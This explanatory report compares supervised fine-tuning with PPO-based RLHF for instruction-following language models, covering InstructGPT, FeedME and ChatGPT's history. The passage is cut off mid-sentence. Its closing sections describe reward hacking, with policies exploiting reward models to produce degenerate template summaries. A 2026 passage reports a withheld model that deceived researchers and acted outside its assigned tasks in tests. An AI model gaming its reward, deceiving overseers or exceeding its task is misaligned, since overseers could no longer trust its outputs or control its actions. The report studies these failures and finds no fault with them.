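# Supervised fine-tuning or PPO-based RLHF: which to ship in an instruction-following language model

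## How a text predictor is turned into a model that follows instructions

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers build it in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model. In post-training, developers train the base model to answer questions and carry out requests.

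The simplest form of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good answers to sample requests and the model learns to imitate them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds another stage of training. People compare answers that the model has produced, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The best-known algorithm for this is proximal policy optimization (PPO). A lab that has finished SFT can ship that model or go on to RLHF. The right choice depends on how much RLHF improves the answers, how often its more difficult training goes wrong, and how each method affects the model's tendency to make things up.

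### What a base model does with a request

A base model extends text. It may follow a question with more questions, because many documents do, such as quizzes, exam papers and lists of frequently asked questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with questions about the capital of Germany and then of Italy. This is a reasonable prediction about web text but useless as a reply.

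Real outputs look much the same. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models and printed samples from GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter base model for the largest of them. Asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 produced more questions, including one about how to get away with murder. Given some code and a question about the purpose of one variable, it produced four multiple-choice options and selected none. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, described a similar case in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). He said that GPT-3, asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might write about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was guessing at a pattern as if the request were text on a random webpage.

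Often the base model can already do what the user asks and lacks only the cue. GPT-3 answered the question about the code in roughly half of its samples. A user can improve the odds by putting a few worked examples before the request, which makes another answer the most likely continuation. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, describes the extra training as a way to "unlock" capabilities that GPT-3 already had. OpenAI argues that this training could teach the model little that was new, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Lambert holds a similar view of light post-training but doubts that it applies to the newest models, whose developers use far more compute for reinforcement learning.

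### Learning from demonstrations

SFT needs demonstrations, which are answers people write for the model to imitate. One prompt in the InstructGPT data is a definition of "serendipity" followed by a request for a sentence that uses it. The labeler, a contractor OpenAI paid to write and judge answers, wrote a sentence that begins "Running into Margaret and being introduced to Tom" and describes this as a lucky case of serendipity. GPT-3, given the same prompt, wrote three more definitions of the word, each followed by another request to use it in a sentence.

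Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the demonstration, and $p_\theta$ for the probabilities that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns. The SFT loss for this one example is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

At each position in the demonstration, the model gives a probability to the token the labeler wrote, based on the prompt and the labeler's earlier tokens. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. For example, if "Running" is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 0.01 as the first word of the answer, it adds about 4.6 to the loss. If training raises that probability to 0.2, it adds only about 1.6. Training repeats this calculation over all the demonstrations, changing the parameters a little each time to reduce the total.

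Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, but on different data. The main change, Lambert explains, is that developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so that the model learns to produce answers rather than predict users' questions. Fine-tuning can work quickly. In one of Lambert's exercises, readers fine-tune a base model of about a billion parameters on a small set of human-written answers. The model rambles and repeats the prompt at first, but after a few hundred updates it answers concisely and stops.

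The weakness of the loss is that it treats only one answer per demonstration as correct. A sentence about finding a lost ring on the beach would have illustrated "serendipity" just as well, but the probabilities at each position must sum to one, so raising the probability of "Running" takes probability away from other openings, good and bad alike. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI study, made the more general criticism that maximising the likelihood of human-written text does not distinguish important errors, such as making up facts, from unimportant ones. The loss penalises a model for expecting "Susan" where the labeler wrote "Margaret", although the swap would not matter to a reader.

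Ouyang and colleagues ran into this mismatch when they trained their SFT models for 16 passes over the demonstrations. The loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after the first pass, the usual sign of overfitting, yet further passes still improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. So the team picked its final SFT models by reward-model score. The SFT models in the paper's comparisons had therefore benefited somewhat from preference data, and a lab with only demonstrations would have had to choose its model some other way.

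### The three steps of InstructGPT

The InstructGPT recipe became the template for RLHF on language models. A team of about 40 contractors supplied the human judgments.

1. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations. This step gives the model the habit of answering.
2. Labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to give higher scores to the answers they preferred. This step adds a way to grade any answer, including answers that no person has read.
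3. The SFT model, which in this role goes by the name of the policy, wrote answers to customers' prompts, and PPO adjusted it towards higher scores from the reward model. A deduction called the KL penalty discouraged it from drifting far from the SFT model. This step lets the model improve on its own answers without a new human label for each one.

The paper reports three training sets of about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts, which differed in size and in where the prompts came from.

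| Step | Training prompts | From labelers | From customers | Human input for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A demonstration |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | None |

The 12,725 SFT prompts contain fewer than 12,725 separate tasks, because labelers often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers made multiple training items from it by sampling different examples. The reward model learned from roughly ten times as many pairs as prompts, because ranking four answers yields six pairs to compare and ranking nine yields 36.

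The origins of the prompts matter more. Nearly nine in ten SFT prompts came from labelers, while customers supplied most of the reward-model prompts and all of the PPO prompts. The main human evaluation also used customers' prompts, though from customers whose data had not been used in training. The paper's SFT and PPO models therefore differ in training data as well as method, and the PPO model had seen far more of the kind of request on which labelers judged it. Some of PPO's advantage may come from that exposure, and the published comparison cannot separate the effect of the data from the effect of the method.

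Developers can repeat the second and third steps, collecting new rankings of the latest policy's answers, although most of OpenAI's comparisons came from the SFT models. Training recipes now have many more stages, but Lambert reports that modern RLHF-trained models still start with instruction fine-tuning. A lab therefore has to decide whether to stop after the first step.

### Imitating answers and scoring them

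SFT trains the model to imitate a fixed set of answers that somebody else wrote, and never labels an answer as bad. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model itself produces, so it can make bad answers less likely as well as good ones more likely.

The contrast is easiest to see in the direction of a single update. In SFT, the update follows

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x), \quad \text{with } y \text{ a demonstration},$$

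which is the direction that makes the demonstration more probable. In the plainest form of reinforcement learning, which PPO refines, the update follows

$$\big(r(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x), \quad \text{with } y \text{ sampled from the model}.$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score and $b$ is a baseline, roughly the expected score for that prompt. The training step makes an answer more probable if it scores above the baseline and less probable if it scores below, since its weight is then negative.

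For the "serendipity" prompt again, the policy might sample a graceful sentence that scores 2, a clumsy one that scores 1, and another definition of the word that scores −3 (the scores are invented). The average is 0, so the update raises the probability of both sentences and lowers that of the definition. SFT can also lower the definition's probability, but only as a side effect of raising the demonstration's, since it has no way to mark the definition as an output to avoid.

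Lambert adds that SFT adjusts the prediction of each token given the text before it, whereas RLHF scores the response as a whole. A summary can read well word by word and still leave out the main point, and a score for the whole summary can reflect that omission. SFT also trains the model only to continue text that a person wrote, but in use the model has to continue its own text, including its own mistakes.

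Reinforcement learning also has two drawbacks. First, it can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes produces, and a base model that nearly always replies to a question with more questions produces few answers worth rewarding. This is why the policy starts from an SFT model. Second, the score is a prediction by the reward model, so any error in that prediction becomes an error in the training target. With SFT, a developer can at least read the answers that the model will learn to imitate.

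### Making things up, with and without a source

"Hallucination" means content that a language model makes up, though *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes that researchers do not agree on exactly what counts. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) separates closed-domain from open-domain hallucination, a distinction firm enough to use throughout this report.

A closed-domain hallucination is information a model adds that is not in the text it was supposed to rely on. One prompt in the InstructGPT paper asks for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini. InstructGPT's list includes eight zucchini, a pound of ground beef and a quarter cup of ketchup. The recipe gives none of those amounts, so they are hallucinated even if they are sensible.

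An open-domain hallucination is a false statement about the world that a model presents as fact when it has no source text to work from. For example, GPT-3 was asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, and it wrote that the pumpkin would pull the cannonball in because "a pumpkin is a strong magnet".

Closed-domain errors are easier to catch than open-domain ones because a person or a program can check the output against the source, while no complete source exists for facts about the world. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* points out that a developer could therefore filter out closed-domain errors, and that there is no clear statistical argument that they are inevitable.

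The distinction also affects how to read published figures. The hallucination rate that Ouyang and colleagues report covers only closed-domain tasks. To test statements about the world, they used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception. A method could do well on one measure and badly on the other. The results are also harder to interpret because the researchers told labelers to put helpfulness above truthfulness when producing the training data, and to reverse that order for the final evaluations.

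### What "reliable" means

The word "reliable" can describe either training or the model it produces. Training is reliable if repeating it with the same data and settings but a different random seed gives a model of about the same quality, and if a small change in the settings does not make the model much worse. A model is reliable if it behaves predictably enough that users can count on it to carry out ordinary requests without making things up.

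The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes how OpenAI, which wanted training that "scales predictably", forecast GPT-4's final loss from smaller runs that used up to 10,000 times less compute. The same report states that GPT-4 "is not fully reliable" because it hallucinates facts and makes reasoning errors. The forecast concerned next-token loss, so it is not evidence that RLHF runs are equally predictable. SFT is not perfectly repeatable either, and Lambert advises training with several random seeds in post-training, including SFT, to get the best final model.

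Reliable training does not guarantee reliable behavior, or the reverse. A team could reproduce, run after run, a model that invents quantities for every recipe, which is a problem with the product. Another team could get a well-behaved model from the one PPO run in five that did not break down, but the failed runs would cause problems for its schedule and compute budget.

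## The case for shipping the simpler method first, and what OpenAI did in 2022

The RLHF recipe starts with SFT, so a lab that plans to go through all three steps will usually have a model it could release after the first. The case for releasing that model has five premises:

1. SFT costs less than PPO and takes less time to get working.
2. When an SFT model misbehaves, its developers can find and fix the fault more easily.
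3. Its answers are nearly as good.
4. It makes things up no more often.
5. An early release brings in requests from real users, which the lab can use to train the later RLHF model.

If all five hold, the lab should ship the SFT model and carry on with RLHF while people use it.

Someone can accept this argument for shipping the simpler method first and still believe that RLHF gives the better model in the end. The argument depends on how large the gap in quality is and how long it lasts, since customers might put up with slightly worse answers for two months but not for two years. It also needs a separate premise about hallucination, because a user can see that an answer is dull but may act on a false one before anyone notices.

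Published figures settle the computing part of the first premise, and OpenAI's history supports much of the last. The claims about faults, quality and hallucination are harder to judge, because they depend on how reward models and PPO runs fail in practice, how people compare answers from the two kinds of model, and how often each kind hallucinates.

### What the training costs

Ouyang and colleagues report the computation used to train their largest models in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for 24 hours, or about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. Their PPO figure is for PPO-ptx, which mixes some ordinary next-token training into the PPO updates so that the model loses less of its skill on standard benchmarks.

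| Training of the 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (GPT-3) | 3,640 | 100% |
| SFT | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| PPO-ptx | 60 | 1.6% |

PPO-ptx used about 12 times as much compute as SFT, but the two together used only 1.8% as much as pretraining. A team that ran PPO ten times and kept only one result would use 600 petaflop/s-days, about a sixth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. Compute is therefore a weak reason for a lab that pretrained its own base model to stop at SFT. The factor of 12 matters more to a company that fine-tunes someone else's downloadable model, because it did no pretraining.

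These figures leave out people's time. RLHF normally needs the same demonstrations as SFT, plus tens of thousands of rankings. To save money, OpenAI had most of its comparisons judged by only one contractor each. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who invented PPO, described how slow comparisons can be in a 2022 interview with Robin Chauhan for the podcast *TalkRL*. In WebGPT, a project to train a model that answers questions by searching the web, a rater might spend half an hour on one pair of answers. The training then used only a single bit of information from that work, which was which answer won. This is an extreme case, and most InstructGPT tasks were simpler, so half an hour is a poor guide to their cost. But a lab that wants careful judgments on hard questions should expect to pay for them.

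Demonstrations also cost money, and RLHF can sometimes do without them. In Arize's *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)*, an interview with two InstructGPT researchers, Long Ouyang said that the team sometimes skipped the supervised step. A few worked examples in the prompt could already get good enough answers from the base model. A lab that skips the step has no SFT model ready to release and would have to pay separately to produce one.

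Engineering time is the hardest requirement to estimate, because the InstructGPT paper does not report it. Schulman told Chauhan that human feedback brings "a lot of new complications". The team has to keep collecting data as the model changes. Raters have consistent biases, such as a preference for long answers, and the instructions that correct for them had grown into unwieldy manuals. Schulman, who invented PPO, helped with InstructGPT's reinforcement-learning infrastructure and training details, and OpenAI had already worked on RLHF for several years. A lab with neither advantage would probably find the gap in effort between SFT and PPO wider than OpenAI did.

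### Finding a fault and fixing it

An early experiment shows how much reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour in ways nobody planned. In 2019 OpenAI used human preferences to train GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2* describes the result as "mostly a smart copying engine". With reinforcement learning applied straight to the base model, only 2.5% of the sentences in its news summaries were new, and the rest were copied word for word from the article. A supervised model wrote 83.6% new sentences, and applying reinforcement learning to that model lowered the figure to 69.6%, so starting from SFT prevented most of the increase in copying.

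This fault was easy to find, since a program can count copied sentences. Fixing it is likely to be harder, because no single training example causes it. InstructGPT had a similar problem with hedging. When asked the cannonball question that had led GPT-3 to call a pumpkin a magnet, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately, and only at the end of a long answer mentioned that the pumpkin might be obliterated. Ouyang and colleagues had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims, and they suspected that the labelers had therefore favoured answers that hedged and that the reward model had learned this preference. To fix this with RLHF, a team would have to rewrite the guidelines, collect new rankings, retrain the reward model and run PPO again. With an SFT model, it could search the demonstrations for needless hedging, rewrite them and retrain with a twelfth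 of the compute.

In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* (2024), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Schulman described how OpenAI fixed a fault in ChatGPT by adding examples to its training data. Early versions would claim to have sent an email or offer to call an Uber, although they could do neither. OpenAI wrote around 30 examples, by Schulman's recollection, in which the assistant explained that it lacked such an ability. Mixed in with all the other data, these were enough to fix the problem, even for abilities that the examples did not cover. The episode suggests that a few well-chosen demonstrations can remove a fault that developers understand. It does not show that pure SFT models are easier to maintain, because ChatGPT also went through reinforcement learning.

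Ryan Lowe, who led the InstructGPT work with Jan Leike, described a limit to this approach in the interview with Arize. He said demonstrations can change a model's behavior drastically, while RLHF allows finer adjustment. If a model writes terrible summaries, it learns little from rankings of one against another, and a few good summaries to imitate will help more. Once the summaries are decent, people may find it easier to say which of two they prefer than to write a better one. Lowe called the best time to switch an empirical question. SFT's advantage therefore looks strongest for fixing large, obvious faults, which are also the faults a lab is most likely to meet in a first release.

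### What early users supplied

OpenAI's experience is good evidence that an early release helps later training. When the InstructGPT project began, customers rarely sent instructions to GPT-3 because it did not follow them, so labelers had to write the first prompts. OpenAI fine-tuned a model on demonstrations and put it on the Playground, a web page where customers could try its models. Customers then began to send the kind of request the model was meant to handle, and those requests became training material for the reward model and for PPO. OpenAI told Playground users in a recurring notice that it might train on their data. The researchers capped prompts at 200 per user, removed personal information, and left out requests that customers' finished products sent through the API.

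Requests from real users were valuable because they differed greatly from the tasks researchers had been using. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions, with about a million examples from each. On customers' prompts, labelers preferred the FLAN model's answer to the SFT model's only 29.8% of the time, and the T0 model's only 26.8%, although the SFT model had trained on far fewer examples. Ouyang and colleagues point to the mix of tasks as an explanation. Classification and question answering dominate academic collections because they are easy to score, but they made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

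The same comparison weakens the premise a little. Labelers wrote most of the SFT prompts, basing some on use cases that people had described when they joined the API waiting list. A lab can therefore learn a good deal about its users before it ships anything. Early users may also be unrepresentative. OpenAI's employees were the first people on that waiting list, which biased the customer base towards the company's own networks.

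Later experience supports the same conclusion as the InstructGPT data. In 2024, Patel told Schulman that the current GPT-4 scored about 100 points above the original on the Elo scale, which ranks models by head-to-head votes. A lead of that size means winning roughly 64% of the time. Schulman credited most of the gain to post-training and listed repeated rounds of deploying a model and collecting new data as one of the causes, though he did not say how much each cause contributed. Users of an RLHF model send requests too, so the benefit does not depend on SFT, but shipping the simpler model first means the requests start to arrive sooner.

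### From davinci-instruct-beta to text-davinci-003

InstructGPT began as a proposal to apply existing RLHF research to a commercial product. Lowe told Arize that Paul Christiano, who then managed OpenAI's alignment team, wrote the original document. In Lucy Andresen's article *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (2022), Ouyang recalled that the idea came up as OpenAI was about to launch its API, when customers had to do "a surprising amount of work" to get useful results from GPT-3.

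Even so, the models that customers could use relied on supervised training for almost two years.

| Model | Release | Base model | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-instruct-beta | January 2021 | GPT-3 | SFT on demonstrations |
| text-davinci-001 | January 2022 | GPT-3 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-002 | 2022 | GPT-3.5 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | PPO against a reward model |
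| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | SFT, then reinforcement learning |

OpenAI announced InstructGPT on 27 January 2022. The announcement explained the three steps of RLHF and reported that labelers much preferred the resulting models to GPT-3. It also said that "these InstructGPT models", in beta for more than a year, were now the default on the API. But according to a note at the bottom of the page, the models on the API were updated versions, trained using the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different training method" that OpenAI would describe in a later publication.

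OpenAI publicly identified that method in autumn 2022, in an index of its models for researchers. It called the method FeedME, short for "feedback made easy", and listed text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 under it. OpenAI also disclosed in the index that text-davinci-002 came from a newer base model, GPT-3.5, a name it had not used in public before. Anyone who had compared text-davinci-002 with the original GPT-3 to see the effect of instruction training had therefore also been comparing two base models.

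FeedME is SFT with an extra source of answers. OpenAI's models write answers to prompts, labelers rate each one for overall quality from 1 to 7, and the answers that score 7 join the human demonstrations as targets to imitate. If $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $S$ the set of model answers and $q(x,y)$ the rating that a labeler gave, the loss is

$$L_{\text{FeedME}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\! \sum_{\substack{(x,y)\in S \\ q(x,y)=7}} \!\log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

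The second sum uses human ratings of the models' own answers. It uses them coarsely, since an answer rated 6 is left out just like one rated 1. But FeedME needs no reward model or PPO, and a person has read and approved every answer that the model learns to copy.

When asked which models had written the rated answers, Leike replied that it was "a mix of previously trained models", with very few samples from base models, if any. A reader relayed this reply in a discussion prompted by *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, and noted that the mix might have included RLHF models. If so, FeedME would have trained text-davinci-002 to imitate some of their behavior, and OpenAI would have shipped a model whose final training run was simpler but which still depended on the whole RLHF pipeline. Leike's reply doesn't settle this, so the first release, davinci-instruct-beta,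 is a cleaner example of shipping SFT first than the two models that followed.

OpenAI moved its API to PPO with text-davinci-003, ten months after announcing that labelers preferred its PPO models. In *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, Scale, which supplied some of OpenAI's labelers, described it as a "true" RLHF model, in contrast to text-davinci-002.

### The dispute over what OpenAI disclosed

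For most of 2022, people outside OpenAI believed that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrects that belief, which its writer had helped to spread. The writer's earlier essay had reported that text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same answer each time it was sampled, and its title had attributed this to RLHF. Over several months, the writer had also discussed the model's odd behavior "due to RLHF" with dozens of people, and nobody had objected. After learning the truth from sources and finding OpenAI's note, the writer retitled the essay and apologised for contributing to a "misinformation cascade". The observations still stood, but as evidence about a model trained with FeedME instead of RLHF.

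In February 2025 another LessWrong contributor accused OpenAI of lying. The contributor argued that readers of the January 2022 announcement would naturally conclude that the API served the RLHF models described there, and that OpenAI left this impression uncorrected until it published the index. A second contributor replied that OpenAI never explicitly said text-davinci-002 was the paper's InstructGPT, but agreed that the documents were easy to misread and that the company had done little to clear up the confusion, although individual researchers had. The accuser then challenged the second contributor to name anyone who had read the documents correctly at the time.

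It is easier to argue that OpenAI misled its readers than that it lied to them, because the note at the bottom of the announcement said that the deployed models used a "slightly different" method. That description was generous, since the method used no reward model and no reinforcement learning. People at OpenAI also kept using one name for models trained by either method. In 2022 Schulman told Chauhan that InstructGPT was the model visitors could try on OpenAI's website, and then explained how the team had trained it with reinforcement learning. Andresen's article, dated ten days before text-davinci-003 came out, quotes Ouyang as saying that the team still used supervised learning but that it was "just not the main one". At that point every text-davinci model on the API was a product of supervised fine-tuning. Schulman and Ouyang may both have had the research models in mind.

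Any conclusions about RLHF that a 2022 study drew from testing text-davinci-002 were based on a model trained with supervised fine-tuning, possibly on answers from RLHF models.

### Why FeedME came first

No first-hand explanation of the choice appears to be public, so what follows is inference. The note in the announcement and the description of FeedME in the index say what OpenAI did but not why. Leike's reply is about the source of the data. In long interviews about instruction-following models, Schulman, Ouyang and Lowe didn't explain why OpenAI gave customers FeedME models when a PPO model with better ratings already existed.

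OpenAI may have found PPO too fragile for a product, but the instability that Ouyang and colleagues report is weak evidence for this. They found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, and they instead used a 6-billion-parameter one, which worked well enough to produce the paper's results.

Another reason is that PPO made the model worse at tasks that some customers cared about. The researchers found that it lowered scores on several public benchmarks, which they called an "alignment tax". PPO-ptx recovered much of the loss, but the model still scored below GPT-3 on two reading comprehension tests and on translation. Customers used the API for all kinds of work, so it would have been risky to make a model with uneven losses the default. OpenAI has not published the same benchmark comparison for FeedME, which may have had an alignment tax too.

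Convenience may also have played a part. Labelers were already rating answers from 1 to 7 when they evaluated OpenAI's models, so top-rated answers would have accumulated as a by-product. Those answers are easy to reuse on a new base model, and GPT-3.5 finished training at the beginning of 2022. A reward model is harder to reuse. Schulman told Chauhan that it becomes less accurate once the policy starts to write answers unlike those the reward model learned from, and the team then has to collect more comparisons.

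All of these fit the argument for shipping the simpler method first, but they don't prove that OpenAI reasoned this way. FeedME may have done better than PPO in unpublished internal tests.

### Schulman's account of the road to ChatGPT

Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told Patel that it came from a project separate from the instruction-following models. His team had built WebGPT and saw that people who ask a question usually want to ask another, so the next version had to hold a conversation. They spent most of 2022 working on a chat assistant based on GPT-3.5. The assistant could browse the web at first, but the team gave browsing less emphasis once they saw how much the model could answer without it. Friends and family tried the assistant while OpenAI considered a public release.

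GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. Its first fine-tuned versions used the methods and data of the instruction-following effort, and Schulman recalled that they caused excitement inside the company. Their answers were occasionally amazing, but they were "clearly also pretty unreliable", hallucinated a lot and gave some "pretty unhinged" outputs. He judged them not ready for release. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, about seven months after training ended. Schulman called instruction following OpenAI's flagship reinforcement-learning effort but did not say whether these versions had been through PPO, so their faults are not evidence against either method.

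Schulman said people forgot about chat for a while. The team later combined the instruction and chat data and found that chat models behaved more sensibly and had a better sense of their own limits. He thought this was because the chat task was clearer. Labelers for chat had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave, while those for the instruction models had to decide what it meant to complete a text "in a nice or helpful way", which confused both them and the model.

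This account doesn't fit a simple contrast between reliable SFT and unreliable RLHF. Schulman compared ChatGPT with the instruction model OpenAI had released a little earlier, evidently text-davinci-003. The earlier model was good at writing and poetry but weaker on facts and on knowing its limitations. Both models were trained with reinforcement learning, and he attributed the difference in reliability to the data and the definition of the task.

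Patel also asked whether an outsider could have built ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman thought one round of training on human-written answers would have fallen short, but several rounds of supervised training, with people editing the model's outputs, could have come "pretty close".

Christiano went further in 2023, two years after leaving OpenAI, when he wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that imitation learning "works nearly as well" for commercial purposes. In the discussion that followed, he called the difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 modest, and said he expected that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect on the world if OpenAI had trained it only on good dialogues. He had more experience with RLHF than most critics of its commercial role, because his team at OpenAI had helped develop it.

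One participant objected that earlier chatbots had failed because they said offensive or controversial things, and that it would be much harder to write demonstrations that prevent this than to train against it with RLHF. Christiano replied that the main problem with the earlier chatbots was their weaker base models. The objector raised the issue again after Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious for hostile replies. The writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained Sydney on chat transcripts without RLHF. If that was right, the objector argued, Sydney showed how much worse a supervised chatbot could be as a product.

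The example depends on a guess about Sydney's training, and Sydney also read search results, which some users filled with text to provoke it. But the exchange showed that the claim that SFT answers are "nearly as good" is ambiguous. Christiano was comparing answers on ordinary tasks. A well-known company also has to care about how its model behaves when thousands of people are trying to embarrass it, and two models with similar average scores may behave very differently under those conditions.

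### A model held back in 2026

More recently, OpenAI put reliability ahead of its schedule. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. Citing *The Wall Street Journal*, Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that in internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and taken actions outside its assigned tasks.

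Neither article identifies reinforcement learning or any other stage of training as the cause. OpenAI made the decision during a rapid run of releases, with GPT-6 Astra out earlier that month and two other GPT-6 models the week before, so customers had a recent model to use in the meantime. That made it easier for OpenAI to wait than it would have been in January 2021, when the alternative to an SFT model was GPT-3 with no instruction training.

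## Training a reward model, and what happens when it is exploited

A reward model can score most ordinary answers correctly and still overrate others. Reinforcement learning searches for answers with higher scores, so it finds some of these overrated answers and trains the language model to produce them. A lab that adds RLHF to SFT therefore depends on a second network whose errors can affect the model it ships.

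### Turning rankings into scores

To build a reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took a language model, removed the final layer, which produces next-token probabilities, and put in one that outputs a single number. The network reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and gives the score $r(x,y)$. A ranking shows which answers a labeler preferred but not by how much, so the loss compares answers in pairs. If the labeler preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss for that pair is

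$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \quad \text{with } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two scores into a predicted probability that a labeler will prefer $y_w$. If $y_w$ scores 1 point higher, the prediction is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are equal, the prediction is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If $y_w$ scores 1 point lower, the prediction is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training reduces the loss by raising the score of $y_w$ relative to that of the other response, and the gradient on the score gap is largest for pairs where the model scores $y_w$ far below the other response.

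The loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave it unchanged, so a single score means nothing until someone sets a zero point. Before PPO began, OpenAI shifted the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0.

OpenAI's labelers agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time. To see how well a reward model could do with such data, the researchers divided the labelers into five groups and repeatedly trained models on data from four of them. The models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time, about as well as another labeler would have. Many of the remaining errors are probably close calls that do little harm. Consistent errors are more dangerous because a policy can learn to produce answers that trigger them.

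The first attempt at training also overfitted. The researchers had shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and a single pass through it made the model worse on new comparisons. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer belongs to eight pairs, so the model trained on the same text up to eight times in that pass. The team solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch and averaging their losses. This also saved computation, because the network processed each of the nine answers once instead of processing 36 pairs. Lambert points out that without averaging, a prompt with nine ranked answers would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

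PPO needs a value function, a network that estimates how much reward to expect, and OpenAI started it from a copy of the reward model. The 175-billion-parameter reward models were unstable in training, which made them a poor starting point, and running both a reward model and a value function of that size would have taken much more compute. OpenAI therefore used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. In preliminary tests, reward models of this size trained stably over a wide range of learning rates and led to equally good policies.

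A capable team could copy these fixes from the paper. Harder problems appear once the reward model works and a policy starts to optimise against it.

### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Reward hacking means raising the reward model's score without raising, or while lowering, the quality people wanted. It differs from optimisation collapse, in which training breaks down and the reward falls or the policy's outputs degenerate. An engineer can often spot a collapse on a chart of the reward. During reward hacking, the reward rises smoothly, as it would in a successful run, so the team finds the problem only if someone reads the answers or measures their quality in some other way.

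A reward model can fit its training comparisons well and still be exploited. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats reward hacking as decision-making with a misspecified model. As the policy changes, the reward model scores answers that are less and less like those it was trained on.

OpenAI saw this with human raters in 2020. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers trained several policies against one reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, labelers preferred them much less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. According to OpenAI's post about the study, the best summaries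 had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the human-written ones. Beyond that point, the reward model had few good human summaries to guide it.

One post came from a 28-year-old man who asked whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. The over-optimised policy wrote a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended with an obscene demand for a change of policy. Its summary of a post about an employee who watched Netflix all day used nearly the same words, again with "stubbornly postponees", "negatively effecting" and a row of question marks. The model had learned a template that scored well whatever the post was about. The summaries still gave the rough gist, but any reader would have noticed something was wrong.

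### Where true quality peaks

Human ratings cost too much to chart this rise and fall in detail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced human raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded both scores. If the proxy score rose while the gold score fell, the apparent progress was false.

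They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, with no KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. To measure how far either method had moved the policy from its starting point, they used the KL divergence,

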